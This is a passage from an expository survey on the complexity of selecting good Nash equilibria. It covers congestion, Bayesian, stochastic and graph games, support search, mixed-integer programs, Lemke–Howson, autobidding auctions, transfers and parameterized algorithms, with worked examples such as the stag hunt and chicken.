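Bounded treewidth helps here too. Deligkas and colleagues combine sampling with dynamic programming. For each player in the current bag of the tree decomposition, their algorithm stores a sampled mixed strategy and the payoff that each pure strategy earns against the players already processed, rounded to a multiple of ε/(2n). Payoffs in a polymatrix game add up, so the algorithm can discard the processed players' strategies. Among partial solutions that agree on the stored information, it keeps the one with the highest welfare.

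If each of the n players has at most ln n strategies, this method finds a 1.5ε-equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time, with welfare at most O(ε) below that of any ε/8-equilibrium. If the number of strategies per player is fixed, it takes polynomial time, provided we treat samples that differ only in the order of their draws as the same.

### Congestion games

In a congestion game, each player chooses a set of resources, such as roads, whose costs depend only on the number of users. A pure equilibrium always exists. The proof uses a quantity called the potential, which is the sum, over all resources, of the resource's cost with one user, with two users, and so on up to its current number of users. When one player switches to a set with a lower cost, the potential falls by exactly as much as that player's cost. There are finitely many outcomes, so these switches must eventually end at an outcome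 where no player can lower their cost by switching.

In a congestion game, players who keep switching strategies to reduce their own costs may need exponentially many moves to reach a pure equilibrium. *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2011) cites the proof that finding a pure equilibrium is PLS-complete. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm for many of these games that finds an outcome in which no player can reduce their cost by more than a constant factor. If some players cause more congestion than others, a pure equilibrium may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-hard, according to *Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (2011).

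Finding the best pure equilibrium can be NP-hard even when finding some pure equilibrium is easy. For example, any graph defines a game in which each of k players chooses a vertex. The resources are the vertices and edges, and each player uses the chosen vertex and every edge touching it. A resource costs 0 if one player uses it and costs each user 1 if more do. The potential is then a small whole number, so the players reach an equilibrium after polynomially many moves.

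The total cost is 0 exactly when the players choose k different vertices with no edges between them. Such an outcome is an equilibrium because costs cannot be negative. Deciding whether a graph has k such vertices is the independent set problem, which is NP-complete. Deciding whether the game has an equilibrium with total cost 0 is therefore NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a cost within any fixed factor of the best.

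For example, suppose there are three players, and edges join each of the vertices a and b to each of 1, 2 and 3. If the players choose 1, 2 and 3, their total cost is 0. But choosing a, b and 1 is also an equilibrium, with a total cost of 4, because no player can reduce their own cost by moving alone.

### Structure, property and complexity

In the table, "simple constraints" are minimum payoffs and forbidden strategies.

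| Structure of the game | What we want | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Full payoff table | The best pure equilibrium | Polynomial |
| Graphical, at most three neighbours | Any pure equilibrium | NP-complete |
| Graphical | A pure strong equilibrium | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Graphical, bounded treewidth | The best pure equilibrium, with simple constraints | Polynomial |
| Graphical, two strategies, at most three neighbours | A mixed equilibrium with one required strategy or payoff | NP-hard, in ∃ℝ |
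| Path, two strategies | The best mixed equilibrium | May require irrational probabilities |
| Tree, two strategies, bounded number of neighbours | A near-best ε-equilibrium | Polynomial |
| Polymatrix, at most three neighbours | An ε-equilibrium with a given welfare | NP-complete |
| Polymatrix, bounded treewidth, at most ln n strategies | A near-best ε-equilibrium | Quasi-polynomial |
| Congestion game | Any pure equilibrium | PLS-complete |
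| Congestion game | The best pure equilibrium | NP-hard |

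## What if the game has private information or several stages?

Even with two players, a full payoff table can be too large to write down if the players can base their actions on private information or on earlier events.

### Private information

In a Bayesian game, each player learns their own type, such as how much they value an item at auction, before acting. Chance draws the types from a known distribution, and a player's payoff depends on their own type and on everyone's actions. A pure strategy assigns an action to each type, so a player with 20 types and three actions has 3²⁰ pure strategies, or about 3.5 billion. Yet 400 probabilities and 360 payoffs are enough to describe a game between two such players.

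A Bayesian game always has a mixed-strategy equilibrium but may not have a pure one. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete, even in symmetric two-player games with equally likely types. The problem is in NP because a pure equilibrium can be written as a list of each type's action, and one can easily check the list by testing each type separately for a profitable deviation.

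The hardness proof starts from set cover, the problem of deciding whether some k of the given subsets together contain every element. Each player has k equally likely types and can choose any subset or any element. The payoffs do not depend on the types:

| Own choice | Opponent chooses a subset | Opponent chooses an element |
|---|---|---|
| **Subset** | 1 | 2 if the subset contains the element, otherwise 1 |
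| **Element** | −3k if the subset contains the element, otherwise 3 | −3k |

The types only provide randomness. A player who chooses a different subset for each type can spread probability evenly over k subsets while still playing a pure strategy.

In the earlier example, the elements are 1 to 4, the subsets are T₁ = {1, 2}, T₂ = {2, 3} and T₃ = {3, 4}, and k = 2. Suppose each player chooses T₁ with one type and T₃ with the other. Both get 1. A player who switched to element 1 would get −6 half the time and 3 otherwise, which averages −1.5. Switching to any other element gives the same average, so this is an equilibrium. If the players used T₁ and T₂ instead, either could earn 3 by switching to element 4.

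For the converse, we first show that no player ever chooses an element in a pure equilibrium:

1. If the opponent chooses an element with at least one type, choosing an element earns at most −3 + 3(k − 1)/k, which is negative. Any subset earns at least 1. So at most one player ever chooses elements.
2. Suppose player 2 sometimes chooses an element. Player 1 could earn at least 1 + 1/k by always choosing a subset that contains it, so player 1's equilibrium strategy must earn more than 1. This requires player 1 to sometimes choose a subset that contains one of player 2's elements. But that element then earns player 2 a negative payoff, and player 2 would switch to a subset.

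Both players therefore choose only subsets, and each gets a payoff of 1. Player 1 uses at most k subsets, and these must together contain every element, since otherwise player 2 could get 3.

### Stages that the players cannot observe

A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, moves between a finite number of states. At each stage, the current state and the players' actions determine the payoffs and the probability of each possible next state. A discount factor makes later payoffs count for less.

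Conitzer and Sandholm studied an extreme case in which the players never learn anything about earlier stages, so a pure strategy is just an infinite list of actions. Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is still PSPACE-hard, even if the game has two players, is symmetric and has no random transitions.

The hardness proof is a reduction from periodic satisfiability. We can think of an instance of this problem as a formula about the variables of two consecutive days, which has to hold for today and tomorrow, for tomorrow and the day after, and so on forever. Deciding whether some infinite assignment satisfies the formula for every pair of consecutive days is PSPACE-complete.

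In the game, each day has n stages, one for each variable. At each stage both players announce a truth value for that day's variable and get 0. At the first stage of a day, a player can instead challenge the opponent by naming a clause, with these consequences:

- The challenger immediately gets 1 if the opponent's current value does not satisfy the clause, and −1 if it does.
- For the rest of that day and the next, the challenger loses 4 whenever the opponent announces a value that satisfies the clause.
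- After that, the players play a version of rock-paper-scissors forever, for tiny payoffs.

The discount factor is close enough to 1 that a later loss of 4 always outweighs an immediate gain of 1. A challenge therefore benefits the challenger only if the opponent's values don't satisfy the clause.

Rock-paper-scissors has no pure equilibrium, so no pure equilibrium of the whole game contains a challenge. In a pure equilibrium, the players must therefore announce values that no player can profit from challenging, and such values satisfy the formula on every pair of days. A pure equilibrium exists exactly when the periodic formula has a satisfying assignment.

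If the game ends after a fixed number of stages, the problem remains NP-hard. The proof uses a similar game that has an ordinary formula and allows challenges only at the first stage.

### Punishing players who deviate

When players can see the current state, they can respond to deviations. In a game on a graph, play moves from state to state forever. In the simplest version, called turn-based, a single player chooses the next state at each step. The constrained existence problem is to decide whether there is a Nash equilibrium in which each player's payoff lies between a given lower and upper threshold.

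Strategies may depend on the entire history, so there are infinitely many of them. The standard method searches for a path through the graph instead. It uses each player's punishment value at a state, the most that the player can guarantee from there if all the others cooperate against them. This is the value of a two-player zero-sum game.

Suppose that payoffs depend only on the long run, as averages do. A path is then an equilibrium outcome exactly when each player's payoff on it is at least their punishment value at every state along it. If this condition holds, the players can agree to follow the path and punish anyone who leaves it. A deviator then gets at most their punishment value, so they gain nothing by deviating. If the condition fails for some player, that player can secure more by leaving the path.

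For example, suppose two players take turns deciding whether to help each other. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. Player 1 can also leave for good.

| State | Choice | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1's turn** | Help | −1 | 3 | Player 2's turn |
| | Do not help | 0 | 0 | Player 2's turn |
| | Leave | 1/2 | 0 | The play stays here, with the same payoffs at every step |
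| **Player 2's turn** | Help | 3 | −1 | Player 1's turn |
| | Do not help | 0 | 0 | Player 1's turn |

Each player's payoff is their long-run average per step. If player 2 never helps, the best that player 1 can do is leave, so player 1's punishment value is 1/2. Player 2's punishment value is 0, because player 1 can refuse to help. We can now check some paths:

- **Both always help.** Each gets (−1 + 3)/2 = 1, so this is an equilibrium outcome.
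- **Only player 1 helps.** Player 1 gets −1/2, which is below 1/2, so this is not an equilibrium outcome.
- **Player 1 always helps, and player 2 helps two times out of three.** Over six steps, player 1 gets 3·(−1) + 2·3 = 3 and player 2 gets 3·3 − 2 = 7. The averages are 1/2 and 7/6, so this is an equilibrium outcome.

The last path is the best equilibrium for player 2. Player 1 is already helping every time and would leave if player 2 helped any less. The game therefore has an equilibrium in which player 2 gets at least 1.1, but none in which player 2 gets at least 1.2.

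### How the complexity depends on the players' objectives

In a concurrent game, all players choose their actions simultaneously and see only the resulting state, so they may not know whom to punish for a deviation. Suppose three players can each press a button, and the play goes left if the number of presses is even and right if it is odd. If nobody was supposed to press and the play goes right, any of the three may have deviated.

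*The Complexity of Pure Strategy Relevant Equilibria in Concurrent Games* (Bhaduri, 2025) describes how Bouyer and colleagues handled this problem by tracking the suspects, the players who could have produced the play so far by deviating alone. The other players' response must prevent every remaining suspect from gaining.

Bouyer and colleagues used this method to determine the complexity of the constrained existence problem for pure equilibria in games where each player either achieves an objective or fails. Bhaduri also asked whether some equilibrium has at least a given number of winners, and whether some equilibrium is Pareto-optimal. An equilibrium is Pareto-optimal here if no play, whether or not it comes from an equilibrium, has all the same winners and at least one more.

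| A player wins if the play… | Payoffs between thresholds | At least a given number of winners | Pareto-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| visits a target state (reachability) | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-hard, in P^NP |
| never visits an unsafe state (safety) | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-hard, in P^NP |
| visits certain states infinitely often (Büchi) | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| visits certain states only finitely often (co-Büchi) | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-hard, in P^NP |
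| has an even number as the lowest state label that recurs forever (parity) | Complete for parallel P^NP | NP-hard, in parallel P^NP | NP-hard, in P^NP |
| has a set of forever-recurring colours that is on a given list (Muller) | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

P^NP contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it can get instant answers to questions in NP. In the parallel version, the algorithm must submit all its questions at once.

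Short certificates are possible because the path can be simple. In a game with s states, a path of at most s² steps followed by a repeating cycle of at most s² steps can achieve any equilibrium payoffs.

An example shows why reachability objectives are hard and Büchi objectives are easy. Suppose one player makes all the choices and always wins. The others cannot deviate, so every path is an equilibrium outcome. The path passes through the variables of a formula, and at each variable that player chooses a state for "true" or "false". Each clause has a player who wins if the path visits one of the clause's literals. All players can win exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

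Now suppose the path returns to the start after the last variable, and the clause players want to see their literals infinitely often. The first player can choose "true" for a variable on one pass and "false" on the next, so everyone wins whatever the formula is.

### Random moves and undecidability

With chance moves and randomised strategies, the constrained existence problem can become undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve it. Hansen and Sølvsten (2020) summarise these results in *∃R-Completeness of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Perfect Information Stochastic Games*. Ummels and Wojtczak proved that the problem is undecidable for turn-based games with 10 players, even if all payoffs are nonnegative and received only when play ends. It is also undecidable for 14 players without chance moves. Das and colleagues later reduced the number of players needed from 10 to five.

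Bouyer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always decide whether a concurrent game without chance moves has an equilibrium in which a given player is certain to win, even if the game has only three players and every player has a reachability objective. The same question is in NP if players can use only pure strategies, so the undecidability comes from the randomised strategies.

The problem becomes decidable again if players must use stationary strategies, which depend only on the current state. There are then only finitely many unknown probabilities, and the problem is in ∃ℝ, as it is for three-player normal-form games.

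Hansen and Sølvsten proved that it is ∃ℝ-complete to decide whether a turn-based stochastic game has a stationary equilibrium that gives each player at least a certain payoff. This holds with seven players even if the graph has no cycles, so every play soon ends. It also holds with 13 players and no chance moves. The known lower bounds for fewer players are weaker. The problem is NP-hard with two players, and with four it is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with an integer.

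In a game without cycles, backward induction easily finds an equilibrium by giving each player a best choice at the last decisions and working back to the start. Ties make it harder to find an equilibrium with a required property. Suppose player 1 always gets 0 and decides whether player 2 or player 3 gets 1. Backward induction can break the tie either way, but players 2 and 3 both get at least 1/2 only if player 1 randomises evenly. In larger games, the probabilities at successive states multiply, and the right way to break ties can depend on a system of quadratic equations.

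Game trees are easier than general graphs without cycles, where different paths can lead to the same state and a stationary strategy must use the same probabilities whichever path the play took. If a two-player tree has no chance moves and the players observe everything, an efficient algorithm finds all equilibrium payoffs. With chance moves, deciding whether some equilibrium meets given payoff demands is NP-complete.

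If the graph has cycles, a stationary equilibrium may not exist. Hansen and Sølvsten showed that deciding whether one exists is ∃ℝ-complete, even without payoff demands.

### Faster algorithms for computing punishments

Recent algorithms have made punishment values much easier to compute. For parity objectives, these values come from two-player parity games. *Favorite Theorems* (2024) describes the quasi-polynomial algorithm that Calude and colleagues found for these games in 2017. For long-run averages, the punishment values come from mean-payoff games. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes quasi-polynomial algorithms, found by an OpenAI model, for mean-payoff games with and without chance moves.

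At about the same time, Soleymani and Farina (2026) reached similar bounds with a more general method in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*. The values of many zero-sum games are a fixed point of a function that never moves two points further apart, where distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. Their algorithm finds approximate fixed points of any such function in quasi-polynomial time. It also approximates the values of discounted stochastic games in which the players move simultaneously.

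In November, *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gave an algorithm that takes N^(O(2^k)) steps for a graph of size N with k chance states. This is polynomial for any fixed k. Parity games without chance moves can be converted into mean-payoff games without chance moves, so they can now be solved in polynomial time too.

The algorithm removes the chance states one at a time. It replaces each one with an ending worth an unknown amount x and solves the smaller game with x as a symbol. Whenever the next step depends on the size of x, the algorithm solves the smaller game again with a trial number in place of x, which shows whether the true value of x is higher or lower. Each chance state therefore roughly squares the running time.

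None of this changes the hardness results above. In the example with the clause players, there is nobody to punish, and the hard part is choosing the path. The undecidability and ∃ℝ-completeness results don't depend on how hard zero-sum games are either.

The new algorithms do help in turn-based games without chance moves if the number of players is fixed. To find a pure equilibrium that gives each player at least a certain long-run average, we can proceed as follows:

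1. Compute every player's punishment value at every state.
2. For each player, choose one of these values as a limit, and delete the states where that player's punishment value is higher. With m players, there are at most N^m combinations of limits to try.
3. In each part of the remaining graph that the play can reach and where it can keep returning to every state, use a linear program to look for a mixture of cycles that gives each player at least their limit and the required payoff.

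Only the first step lacked a polynomial-time algorithm, so the whole procedure now runs in polynomial time. For parity objectives, we can similarly try every set of winners, delete the states from which a loser could force a win, and search the remaining graph for a path with exactly those winners.

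## What can an algorithm designer do about the hardness?

Finding the best equilibrium of a bimatrix game is NP-hard. A user who needs one can either run an exact algorithm and accept that it is slow on some games, or switch to an easier problem.

### Searching through the supports

The simplest exact method tries one pair of supports after another and solves the linear program for each. Porter and colleagues made it practical for finding a single equilibrium by choosing a good order and skipping hopeless supports:

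1. Choose the sizes of the two supports. Try equal sizes first, from small to large, then sizes that differ by one, and so on.
2. For each set S₁ of rows of the chosen size, discard every column that is worse for player 2 than some other column against every row in S₁.
3. If some row in S₁ is now worse for player 1 than another row against every remaining column, go on to the next S₁.
4. Otherwise, pair S₁ with each set S₂ of remaining columns of the right size. Skip S₂ if some row in S₁ is worse than another row against every column in S₂.
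5. Solve the linear program for S₁ and S₂, and stop if it has a solution.

In the stag hunt, if S₁ contains only stag, player 2 gets 4 from stag and 3 from hare. The algorithm discards hare and finds the equilibrium in which both hunt stag.

To find the best equilibrium, we can maximise welfare in each linear program, but we also have to keep searching after the first success. This version of chicken shows why:

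| | Player 2 stops | Player 2 goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 stops** | 9, 9 | 4, 10 |
| **Player 1 goes** | 10, 4 | 0, 0 |

The search first finds a pure equilibrium, in which one driver stops and the other goes, with welfare 14. In another equilibrium, each driver stops with probability 4/5. Stopping then earns 9·4/5 + 4·1/5 = 8 and going earns 10·4/5 = 8, so each driver expects 8 and the welfare is 16.

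The search can end early only if it finds an equilibrium that reaches a known upper bound, such as the highest total payoff in the table. Otherwise it has to check every pair of supports. If each player has 300 strategies, there are 90,000 pairs of supports of size one, about two billion of size two and about 2 × 10¹³ of size three.

### A mixed-integer program

In 2005, Tuomas Sandholm, Andrew Gilpin and Vincent Conitzer found a way to select the supports with a general-purpose solver, using a mixed-integer program. This is a linear program in which some unknowns must be whole numbers.

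Each pure strategy has three unknowns. For row i, these are its probability x_i, its regret r_i and a binary variable b_i, which must be 0 or 1. The regret is the amount by which row i falls short of player 1's best payoff v₁ against player 2's mixed strategy. The constraints for player 1 are:

- The x_i are at least 0 and add up to 1.
- r_i = v₁ − (the sum of A_ij·y_j over all j), and r_i ≥ 0.
- x_i ≤ 1 − b_i.
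- r_i ≤ U₁·b_i, where U₁ is the difference between player 1's highest and lowest payoffs.

If b_i is 1, player 1 cannot use row i, and the last constraint has no effect because no regret needs to exceed U₁. If b_i is 0, player 1 may use row i, but its regret must be 0. With matching constraints for player 2, the solutions are exactly the Nash equilibria of the game.

In an equilibrium, v₁ and v₂ are the players' payoffs, so we can find the best equilibrium by maximising v₁ + v₂. Any other linear objective or constraint works in the same way:

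- **Worst-off player:** Add an unknown t with t ≤ v₁ and t ≤ v₂, and maximise t.
- **Forbidden strategy:** Set b_i = 1.
- **Required strategy:** Maximise x_i and check whether the result is positive.
- **At most k strategies per player:** Require at least n − k of each player's binary variables to be 1.

### Solving the stag hunt

Let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 hunt stag. The payoffs range from 0 to 4, so U₁ = U₂ = 4. We want to maximise v₁ + v₂.

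A solver usually starts by letting the binary variables take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program called the relaxation. Player 1's regret for stag, v₁ − 4q, is at most 4b, where b is the binary variable for stag, and b is at most 1 − p. So v₁ is at most 4q + 4(1 − p), and similarly v₂ is at most 4p + 4(1 − q). These bounds add up to 8, so no equilibrium has welfare above 8.

The relaxation can reach 8 without describing an equilibrium, for example with p = q = 1/2, v₁ = v₂ = 4 and all binary variables equal to 1/2. If this happens, the solver splits the problem in two:

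- **Player 1's binary variable for stag is 1.** Player 1 always hunts hare. The relaxation now has a maximum of 5.25.
- **Player 1's binary variable for stag is 0.** Stag has no regret, so v₁ = 4q and q must be at least 2/3. The maximum is still 8, so the solver may have to split again:
  - If player 2's binary variable for stag is 1, then q = 0, which is impossible here.
  - If it is 0, then v₂ = 4p. The welfare is 4p + 4q, which reaches 8 only if p = q = 1. The two binary variables for hare can then be 1, so this is an equilibrium.

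The solver has found an equilibrium with welfare 8, so it can discard the branch where player 1 always hunts hare, because welfare there cannot exceed 5.25. It never needs to find the equilibrium in which both hunt hare. This technique, called branch and bound, saves a lot of work when the bounds are close to the true values, but otherwise the solver may have to split the problem exponentially many times.

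### How the exact methods perform

Porter and colleagues compared their support search with the Lemke–Howson algorithm on 24 classes of two-player games. They generated 100 games per class, with 300 strategies per player, and stopped each run after 30 minutes. The support search had a lower median running time in every class. In games with independent random payoffs, it solved every instance with up to 1,000 strategies per player, while Lemke–Howson solved none with more than 600.

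Sandholm, Gilpin and Conitzer used games from the same collection, GAMUT. Their mixed-integer program was faster than Lemke–Howson but slower than the support search. Many games in the collection have a pure equilibrium, which helps the support search because it tries small supports first, so they also generated games whose equilibria all have medium-sized supports. On those games, the mixed-integer program was far faster than the support search, but Lemke–Howson was faster still.

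These comparisons are about finding any equilibrium. The two older methods can be extended to find the best one, but they were orders of magnitude slower at this than the mixed-integer program.

Some versions of the program let players use strategies with positive regret but minimise that regret. The solver can then stop at any time and return an ε-equilibrium with a proven value of ε.

### When the strategies are too many to list

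Suppose each player decides which of 50 projects to fund within a budget. A player may have up to 2⁵⁰ pure strategies, so even one binary variable per strategy is too many. In *integer programming games*, each player's strategies are described as the feasible solutions of an integer program rather than listed.

Dragotto and Scatamacchia (2021), in *The ZERO Regrets Algorithm*, give a method that can find, list and select pure equilibria in these games. It starts with the best outcome, whether or not it is an equilibrium, and gradually adds constraints that every equilibrium must meet. We can follow the idea in the earlier game where two players get 0.9 each if both cooperate, but defecting always earns a player 0.05 more:

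1. The best outcome is mutual cooperation, with welfare 1.8. Player 1 would gain by defecting, so we add the constraint that player 1 must get at least as much as from defecting. This rules out every outcome in which player 1 cooperates.
2. The best remaining outcome has welfare 0.95, with only player 2 cooperating. Player 2 would gain by defecting, so we add the same constraint for player 2.
3. Only mutual defection remains. Nobody gains by deviating, so it is the best pure equilibrium.

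*Branch-and-Cut for Mixed-Integer Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2025) combines such constraints with branching. Its algorithm also covers games in which a player's permitted strategies depend on the other players' strategies. When it terminates, it has either found a pure equilibrium or shown that none exists.

### Why following a path does not select the best equilibrium

The Lemke–Howson algorithm is often fast, so a designer might hope to steer it towards a good equilibrium. We can think of it as giving a player a large bonus for using one pure strategy. The modified game normally has a single equilibrium, in which that player uses the strategy and the opponent plays a best response. The algorithm follows this equilibrium as the bonus changes, until the bonus is zero. The user can choose only which strategy gets the bonus.

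In the version of chicken above, suppose player 1 gets a bonus for going. Player 1 then goes and player 2 stops, which remains an equilibrium as the bonus shrinks to zero. If player 1 instead gets a bonus for stopping, player 1 stops and player 2 goes. Bonuses for player 2 lead to the same two outcomes, so all four starting points lead to an equilibrium with welfare 14, while the best equilibrium has welfare 16.

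If each player has n strategies, the algorithm has only 2n starting points. It can therefore find at most 100 of the roughly 10¹⁵ equilibria in the earlier game with 50 strategies per player.

It is also hard to predict which equilibrium the algorithm will return. In End-of-the-Line, the problem that defines PPAD, the end of any path is a valid answer. If we instead ask for the other end of the path from the given vertex, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete. *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* (Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani, 2010) turns this problem into a bimatrix game where the equilibrium the algorithm returns reveals the end of that path.

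The main difficulty was that the bonus could go to any of the 2n strategies, so Goldberg and colleagues put two copies of a smaller game inside a larger one. At least one copy does not contain the strategy with the bonus, and the equilibrium in that copy gives the answer. Finding any of the equilibria that Lemke–Howson could return is therefore PSPACE-complete. Since PSPACE contains NP, this is at least as hard as finding the best equilibrium of a bimatrix game.

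They proved the same for the tracing procedure, which John Harsanyi proposed in 1975 as a way to select one equilibrium from many. The players start with beliefs about what the others will do. Each player's payoff is a weighted average of what they expect under these beliefs and what they get against the others' actual strategies. The weight on actual play starts at 0 and ends at 1, but it may have to reverse direction exponentially many times.

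This procedure may not select a good equilibrium. If each hunter in the stag hunt initially thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, each expects 2 from stag and 2.5 from hare. Both choose hare, and hare remains the better choice as the weight on actual play grows. The procedure ends at welfare 4, although 8 is possible.

### Relying on a guarantee for every equilibrium

We do not have to search for a good equilibrium if all equilibria are good enough. The price of anarchy measures how bad they can be. It is the highest possible welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. It is unbounded in general bimatrix games, since the fallback equilibrium in the satisfiability game can be arbitrarily bad, but it is bounded in some narrower classes.

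One example is online advertising, where automated bidders buy advertising space for their clients. Each bidder multiplies its client's values for all items by a single number and bids the results. The highest bidder for each item wins it and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder tries to win as much value as possible without paying more in total than the items it wins are worth to the client. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria*, credit Aggarwal and colleagues with proving that the price of anarchy in these auctions is at most 2, where welfare is the total value of the items to their winners.

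A small example shows how almost half of the welfare can be lost:

| | Value of item A | Value of item B | Multiplier | Bid for A | Bid for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bidder 1** | 100 | 1 | 200 | 20,000 | 200 |
| **Bidder 2** | 0 | 100 | 1 | 0 | 100 |

Bidder 1 wins both items. It pays nothing for A and 100 for B, which is less than their total value of 101. Bidder 2 could win B only by paying 200 for an item worth 100, which it may not do. The welfare is 101, but it would have been 200 if bidder 2 had won B.

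Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to find an equilibrium whose welfare is within a factor of 2 − ε of the best equilibrium's, for any constant ε > 0. It is also NP-hard to decide whether any equilibrium achieves more than a 1/2 + ε fraction of the highest possible welfare. A user who accepts a factor of 2 can take any equilibrium, but no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a smaller constant factor unless P = NP.

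The proof starts from the label cover problem, in which one labels the vertices of a graph to satisfy as many of the edges' conditions as possible. It is NP-hard to distinguish graphs where all conditions can hold at once from graphs where only a small share can. In the auction, high and low multipliers stand for "true" and "false", and each edge has its own bidder. If an edge's condition fails, its bidder has money to spare and wastes another item, as bidder 1 does in the example. The highest equilibrium welfare is roughly the number of edges plus the number of conditions that can hold at once. With 1,000 edges, it is about 2,000 if all conditions can hold and not much more than 1,000 if very few can.

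Finding some equilibrium of the auctions in this proof is easy, so all the difficulty is in finding a good one. The results are worse for the auctioneer's revenue, which is NP-hard to approximate within a factor of a certain power of the logarithm of the auction's size.

An auctioneer can improve the welfare guarantee by using estimates of the bidders' values to set minimum prices. If the estimates have accuracy γ, from 0 for no information to 1 for perfect information, every equilibrium is within a factor of 2/(1 + γ) of the highest possible welfare, or 4/3 when γ = 1/2. Improving on the factor of 2/(1 + γ) is again NP-hard for γ below 1.

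### Changing the game

A designer can also change the players' incentives so that a good outcome becomes an equilibrium. Subsidies can do this, but they require money from outside the game. In *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) let the players pay one another instead. Each player promises payments to the others, who receive them only if they follow their prescribed strategies.

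In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate but could gain 0.4 by defecting, which would leave the other with 0. If each promises the other 0.4 for cooperating, the payments cancel out when both cooperate, but a player who defects loses the incoming 0.4 and so gains nothing. Promising 0.4 is worthwhile because each player would lose 0.6 if the other defected.

Transfers between the players can sustain the outcome with the highest welfare in any bimatrix game. If player 2 deviates from that outcome, the total payoff cannot rise, so player 1 loses at least as much as player 2 gains. Player 1 is therefore willing to pay enough to prevent the deviation, and the same holds with the players exchanged. We can read this outcome off the payoff table, so the transfers make an NP-hard selection problem easy.

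Without a mediator, the transfers guarantee that no player gains by changing their promises alone or their strategy alone, but a player might still gain by changing both. Liu and colleagues solve this with a mediator who offers each player the payments and the strategy as a single package to accept or decline.

The other limitation is that the best outcome may be hard to find, as it is in polymatrix games, where each player plays a separate bimatrix game with each neighbour. Liu and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for these games, but it finds only a stationary point, where small changes to the strategies do not raise the welfare to first order. In the stag hunt, the welfare is 6pq − p − q + 4, where p and q are again the probabilities of hunting stag. If both players hunt hare, a small increase in p or q lowers the welfare, so the algorithm could stop there, with half the best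 possible welfare.

Other designers control the rules that determine rewards. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat, 2026) studies a platform that divides users' attention among creators, whose work improves when others put in effort too. The platform promises each creator i a share p_i, and the shares add up to at most 1. The creator's payoff is p_i times the quality of their work, minus the cost of their effort. Whatever the shares, there is a pure equilibrium that is at least as good for every creator as any other equilibrium. But finding the shares that maximize total quality is NP-hard, and so is approximating that maximum.

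The difficulty arises because the platform wants a large group of creators who are almost all linked to each other, and finding one is much like finding a clique. Suppose full effort costs 0.1 and produces work of quality 0.2, plus 0.1 for each linked creator who also makes full effort. A creator with no active links needs a share of 0.1/0.2 = 1/2 to make the effort worthwhile, so the platform can support only two such creators. In a group of four creators who are all linked to each other, each produces work of quality 0.5 and needs a share of only 1/5.

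Ohayon and colleagues also show that the problem is easier on random instances. As the number of creators N grows, a simple greedy algorithm achieves a 1 − O(N^(−1/4)) fraction of the maximum welfare with high probability.

### Changing the concept or fixing a parameter

If a trusted mediator is available, the players can use the best correlated equilibrium, which linear programming finds in polynomial time for normal-form games. If they must randomise independently, the designer can check whether the problem becomes easy when some parameter is small.

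The most natural parameter is k, the largest number of strategies that each player may use. Trying all supports of this size takes time n^(O(k)). Doubling n multiplies the running time by about 64 at k = 3 and by about a million at k = 10. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if some algorithm solves it in time f(k)·n^c, where the exponent c does not depend on k. Doubling n then multiplies the running time by the same factor for every k.

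Hermelin, Huang and colleagues (2010), in *Parameterized Two-Player Nash Equilibrium*, combine earlier results to show that this is probably impossible for k alone. They also identify three cases in which a second parameter, ℓ, makes it possible:

| What is limited | Time to find an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Each player uses at most k strategies | n^(O(k)), but not n^(o(k)) unless FPT = W[1] |
| The same, and each row and column has at most ℓ nonzero payoffs for each player | ℓ^(O(kℓ))·n^(O(1)) |
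| Player 1 has only k strategies and ℓ different payoff values | ℓ^(O(k²))·n^(O(1)) |
| Each player uses at most k strategies, there are ℓ different payoff values and the game's graph has locally bounded treewidth | f(k, ℓ)·n^(O(1)) |

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not affect the lower bound in the first row.

The algorithm for games with few nonzero payoffs builds a graph with a vertex for each row and column, and an edge wherever a payoff is nonzero. Suppose the strategies in an equilibrium, together with their neighbours in the graph, form several separate pieces. If at least one payoff among the strategies in use is nonzero, some piece contains strategies of both players. The players can then use only the strategies in that piece, with their probabilities scaled up, and still be in equilibrium. The algorithm therefore only needs to examine connected pieces of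 the graph, plus a special case with two pieces in which both players get 0. There are few such pieces because each vertex has few neighbours.

The same search can also maximise welfare. When the players restrict themselves to one piece, they interact more often, so their payoffs do not fall. (Hermelin and colleagues show that these payoffs are never negative if n is large enough.) The search can therefore find the best equilibrium with at most k strategies per player in a connected piece, by maximising welfare in the linear program for each candidate.

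Having few nonzero payoffs does not by itself make an equilibrium easy to find. Chen, Deng and Teng proved that even when each row and column has at most ten nonzero payoffs, no algorithm finds an ε-equilibrium in time polynomial in n and 1/ε unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time.

### Can we expect players to reach the best equilibrium?

Conitzer and Sandholm conclude from their hardness results that in large enough games, we cannot expect players to always play the equilibria that these concepts prescribe. Players might calculate an equilibrium, find it by intuition or learn it gradually, but each of these is a kind of computation. If some group of players always reached the best equilibrium quickly, we could solve NP-hard problems quickly by simulating those players on a computer. Conitzer and Sandholm acknowledge that this argument could fail if human brains are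 more powerful than computers, which is possible in principle.

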